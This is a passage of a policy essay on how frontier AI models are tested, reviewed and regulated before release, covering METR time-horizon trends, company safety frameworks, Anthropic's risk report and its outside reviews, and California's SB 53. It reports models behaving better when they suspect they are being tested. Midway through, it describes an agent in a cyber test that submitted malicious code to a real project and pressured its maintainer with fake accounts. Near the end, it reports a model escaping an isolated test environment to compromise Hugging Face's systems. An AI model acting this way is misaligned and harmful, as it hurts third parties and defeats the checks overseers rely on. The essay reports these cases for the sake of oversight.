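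In infrastructure, too, the use of generative AI began with supporting tasks. Staff at Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power station, use it to search technical documents, and it has no control over the reactor. It could still cause trouble by returning an outdated procedure, but an engineer would have a chance to notice.

### How fast time horizons grow

As agents take on longer tasks, people have fewer occasions to check them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks this change by measuring a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about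 every seven months, according to METR (2026).

If the recent trend continued during a 12-month review, time horizons would double 3.3 times, and the longest would rise from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. The approval would still be valid for the model under review, which would not have changed, but most customers would want a newer model that nobody had reviewed.

A time horizon is a poor measure of reliability, because a model at its horizon fails every other task. METR's method assumes that the chance of success falls steadily as tasks get longer. In a simple version, the chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is

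1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *h* is the time horizon and *k* determines how steeply success falls. Suppose that *h* is 27 hours and that the model completes 80 percent of tasks a fifth as long, which makes *k* about 0.86. The table shows how quickly the length shrinks as the required success rate rises.

| Required success rate | Longest task, in skilled human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
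| 90% | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The last row is the least certain. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. The true length at 99 percent could therefore be several times shorter or longer. Failing a task is also different from doing harm, since most failed programs don't run.

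METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than its individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied METR's assumptions about how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizon estimates could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the doubling time were 10 percent shorter or longer, horizons would grow between about eightfold and thirteenfold during a 12-month review.

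A more serious objection is that METR's tasks may not resemble ordinary work. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that it expects horizons for different kinds of work to vary by several orders of magnitude. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicted.

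Models seem weakest where success is hard to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Regulators may therefore have more time than the headline trend implies, especially for jobs that depend on judgement. They have less time in software and cybersecurity, where METR's tasks are closest to the real work.

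### What it would take to test long tasks

Suppose a buyer wants 95 percent confidence that an agent succeeds on at least 99 percent of tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. By the exact version of the 3/*p* rule, the agent has to complete 299 such tasks without a failure. Those tasks would take one skilled person 8,073 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

The agent may finish much faster, but someone has to create the tasks, and skilled people have to do them at least once if the tester wants to know how long they take. The rest takes little work if a computer can check the results, as with a program that must pass certain tests. Some results need expert judgment, as with a treatment plan, and that could take as long as creating the tasks.

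If the trend continues for another year, 299 tasks at the new horizon would represent about 81,000 hours. *E* grows for cars as the permitted failure rate falls, but for agents it can grow tenfold in a year even if the standard stays at 99 percent, which is far below the standard in aviation.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

In the United States, a general-purpose model does not need a regulator's approval before release. The nearest equivalent is a framework that each large developer writes for itself. In it, the developer lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards it will add when a model approaches them.

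These internal gates do sometimes slow or pause development. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some development of its Astra model and tightened restrictions on testing it, according to *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic later reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). A company that pauses gives its competitors time to catch up, so these decisions are some evidence that the frameworks matter.

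The company that has to pass the gate can also change its requirements. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop, regardless of what competitors did, if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

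Flexibility is useful when nobody knows which tests will matter next year. Medical regulators allow some flexibility through change plans, but a device maker that wants to lower its pass marks generally has to go back to the FDA. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. These may be better than the old thresholds, but no outsider had the power to reject them.

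### Tests before release

Developers test a new model for dangerous abilities, and some let outsiders test it too. Such a test is reassuring only if the model fails it. When a model can't break into a simulated network, the tester learns something about the limit of its abilities. Once models succeed every time, the tester can no longer find that limit without a harder test.

Testers are running out of harder tests for AI models. In the first round of testing, two OpenAI models beat the most difficult simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had built for hacking tests (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). METR introduced an enlarged set of tasks and, only weeks later, described it as nearly saturated in its *Progress Report* (2026). Models also often suspect that they are being tested and behave better when they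 do, which weakens the evidence from any test of their behaviour.

Realistic tests can be dangerous. In one cyber test, the AI Security Institute gave agents the internet access that a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents used it against real people and systems. The institute later reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found that no harm had resulted.

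After reporting the incident in August, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them. It had resumed most of its testing by October 1, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause was sensible, but no rule required developers to hold back new models until it ended. Isolating agents from the internet also makes tests safer but less like real attacks.

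The institute cannot require developers to show it a model either. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that both companies would stop giving it new models. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share models with the institute before release, but dropped that request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). When a gate depends on a foreign government's permission, that government can block the testing without blocking the product's release.

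### Anthropic's risk report

After testing, a developer has to decide what the results mean. Anthropic does this in a risk report, which resembles a safety case. The August edition runs to 186 pages and covers models that existed on July 15. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues, among other things, that

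- its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal,
- severe misalignment that it has failed to notice is very unlikely, and
- its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the remaining cases.

This structure lets critics challenge a particular claim. Anthropic also lists reasons why it might be wrong, including the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models get larger. But the case relies heavily on words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", where a case for an aircraft would use failure rates. If there were a 2 percent chance of hidden misalignment and a 60 percent chance that safeguards would stop it from causing a catastrophe, the remaining risk would be 0.8 percent. If the chances were 5 percent and 50 percent, the risk would be 2.5 percent, about three times as high, and nobody could tell from test records which pair is right.

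Anthropic included Claude's review of its risk assessment, although Claude is one of the models the assessment covers. Claude may find real errors, but a hidden fault in the model could also affect its review, so the review shouldn't count as independent.

According to a blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since the previous edition. It also discovered that a filter against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months. A run-time safeguard helps only if someone checks that it is switched on and covers everything it should.

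### METR's reviews

METR reviewed Anthropic's misalignment argument in October and concluded that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public edition led them to think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the published evidence.

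A conclusion that rests on a model's limited abilities goes out of date quickly. The table shows how much time horizons would have grown since July 15 at the 3.6-month rate. This is only a rough guide because the trend describes leading public models, not Anthropic's in particular.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since July 15 | Growth in time horizon on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes its risk report | August 14 | 30 | 21% |
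| METR reviews the misalignment argument | October 20 | 97 | 85% |
| METR reviews the risk from automated AI research | November 5 | 113 | 104% |

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, an outsider identified the crossing almost four months later, when the trend had doubled. Reviews that arrive this late can correct a company's methods but can't prevent the release of the model they assess.

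METR had been more critical of an earlier edition. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. The relevant tests were saturated, so Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if all 16 had agreed, about one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed.

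The quality of outside review also depends on access. For the October review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR saw much more in the more detailed study behind the November review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean readers must trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's.

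On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR employees nearly the same access as its own risk team, according to the Japanese report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). The company also gave up its veto over METR's published risk analysis. METR had taken on the October review under the earlier terms. Amodei compares the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks.

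In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison between METR and a bank supervisor, because METR is small, Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has, and it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A bank supervisor works for an agency that can punish the bank. METR is more independent than the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, since METR's staff don't work for Anthropic. But the FAA could refuse Boeing a certificate, while METR can only publish its opinion.

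Cotra instead worries that it is too early to talk about auditing AI companies, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor can check whether a company kept a promise but can't certify a level of risk that nobody knows how to measure. She therefore wants companies to publish their evidence so that other researchers can help develop the methods.

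### SB 53, agreed pacing and the White House accord

California was the first American state to regulate the developers of the most advanced models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish information about each new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size. The state doesn't approve models and can't use SB 53 to stop a release merely because the evidence of its safety is weak.

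Ziosi and twelve colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that governments face an "evidence dilemma", much like Collingridge's, in which early rules may be ineffective but waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design and disclose their own precautions, and public bodies check the disclosures. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

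The Carnegie group does not regard the law as sufficient and says California still has to strengthen the organisations that test models, ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One member of the group now works for Anthropic and another for the state office that receives incident reports, so they know the system well but have a stake in it. The "verify" half of the approach is currently weaker, because a state that receives a framework still needs people who can judge whether it is any good.

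State policy leaders from California, Illinois and New York have proposed going further with their Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework of September 4, which Mills (2026) describes in *AI Regulation Push Demands Verified Development Pacing*. Developers and policymakers would negotiate a shared pace of development, and independent organisations would verify that companies kept to it. This is the only proposal that works by lengthening *C* in the test *E* + *R* < *C*. Companies may welcome an agreement that also binds their competitors, but Mills notes that the states lack the authority to impose one. It would also not bind developers abroad.

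The federal government relies on voluntary commitments. Several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

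The auditors will therefore start a month before they have standards to audit against. The gap is short compared with the delays to the EU AI Act, and auditors need time to learn how a company works anyway. The larger problem is that each company chooses its own auditor. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported much more truthfully when the regulator assigned and paid them, and the White House could arrange the same for AI companies.

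### Should testing come before regulation?

In *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*, Harding (2026) reports Andrew Bailey's argument that people must understand and control powerful AI systems before regulating them. The history of device approval offers some support, since reviews became shorter after the FDA published clear guidelines, and writing clear guidelines requires understanding the product.

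But testing depends on access, and in September the British institute seemed likely to lose it. A law requiring developers to submit models for testing would itself be regulation, and it would make Bailey's preferred order possible. The law could start without a pass mark, and legislators could add one when they knew enough.

President Trump told foreign leaders on November 19 that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. Supporters can cite the harm from delay and the risk that a slow American gate would benefit developers in China. The position isn't entirely fixed. The Straits Times notes that Trump has often dismissed binding safety requirements, yet his AI task force announced in October that developers must report security incidents.

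The argument that delaying deployment does harm is strongest for uses that have a good record and would replace something that harms people, such as driverless cars on city streets. It is weaker for a new model that can attack computer networks, because a month's wait may matter little to customers, while a single failure could do harm in many places at once. A single rule for both would be too strict for the cars or too lax for the model.

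### Approving each use instead of the model

Sector regulators avoid this problem by approving a product for a stated purpose, and they could do the same with general-purpose models. A hospital or its supplier would seek approval to use a particular model for a particular task. The approval would cover only that use, which would restore a fixed operating domain.

It also makes testing much less work. Suppose an agent checks prescriptions against patients' records, a job that takes a pharmacist two minutes. Showing 99 percent success with 95 percent confidence still takes 299 cases, but those take a pharmacist only ten hours, compared with 8,073 hours for the same number of 27-hour tasks. Showing 99.9 percent takes 2,995 cases and about 100 hours. The hospital can store the cases and rerun them whenever the supplier changes the model, but it would need to add new ones to keep developers from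 tuning the model to the old set.

A change plan could cover these updates if the hospital controlled when they happened. Suppliers would have to announce changes and keep the approved version available until the hospital had tested the new one. Otherwise the hospital could find that it was already using a model nobody had approved for the task.

The approval would cover the controls around the model. Mills describes guidance from September in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority told firms that these controls, which it calls "harness engineering", are critical for reliable results. For the prescription agent, the controls might include permission to read records but not to change them. This works like the limits that keep a driverless car inside its permitted area.

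Such a limit is harder to guarantee for an agent than for a car. A car cannot extend its own map, but a capable agent may find a password or a software flaw that gets it past a restriction. Mills reports that an OpenAI model broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separate systems that the agent cannot alter therefore have to enforce the limits, and testers should try to break the limits with the strongest model available.

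Approval by use also divides the evidence among many regulators. Suppose a model makes a certain dangerous error once in 100,000 actions. A hospital that runs 1,000 actions a day would see it about once every 100 days and might blame bad luck. Across 500 such hospitals, it would happen five times a day. Someone has to collect the incidents and notice the pattern, even when the same fault appears in a bank and a power company. SB 53's reporting system could be expanded to do this, but its threshold for a serious incident is too high to catch small errors like this.

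Approving specific uses of a model does not address every danger. Criminals who want help with a cyberattack will not seek approval, so the developer still needs tests and safeguards for the model as a whole. Developers also use their most capable models internally before selling them, and sometimes without ever selling them. A gate at the point of sale would miss any harm these models did inside the company. METR studied this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to internal models, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

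After that pilot, METR (2026) judged that assessing a whole company at regular intervals was much more promising for misalignment than assessing one model at its public release. The closest precedent among the sector gates is the UN rule's audit of how carmakers manage software updates, whose result can stay valid for three years. At the 3.6-month rate, time horizons would double ten times in that period, so audits of AI developers would have to be much more frequent. The auditor would also need the power to suspend a model's internal use as well as its sale.
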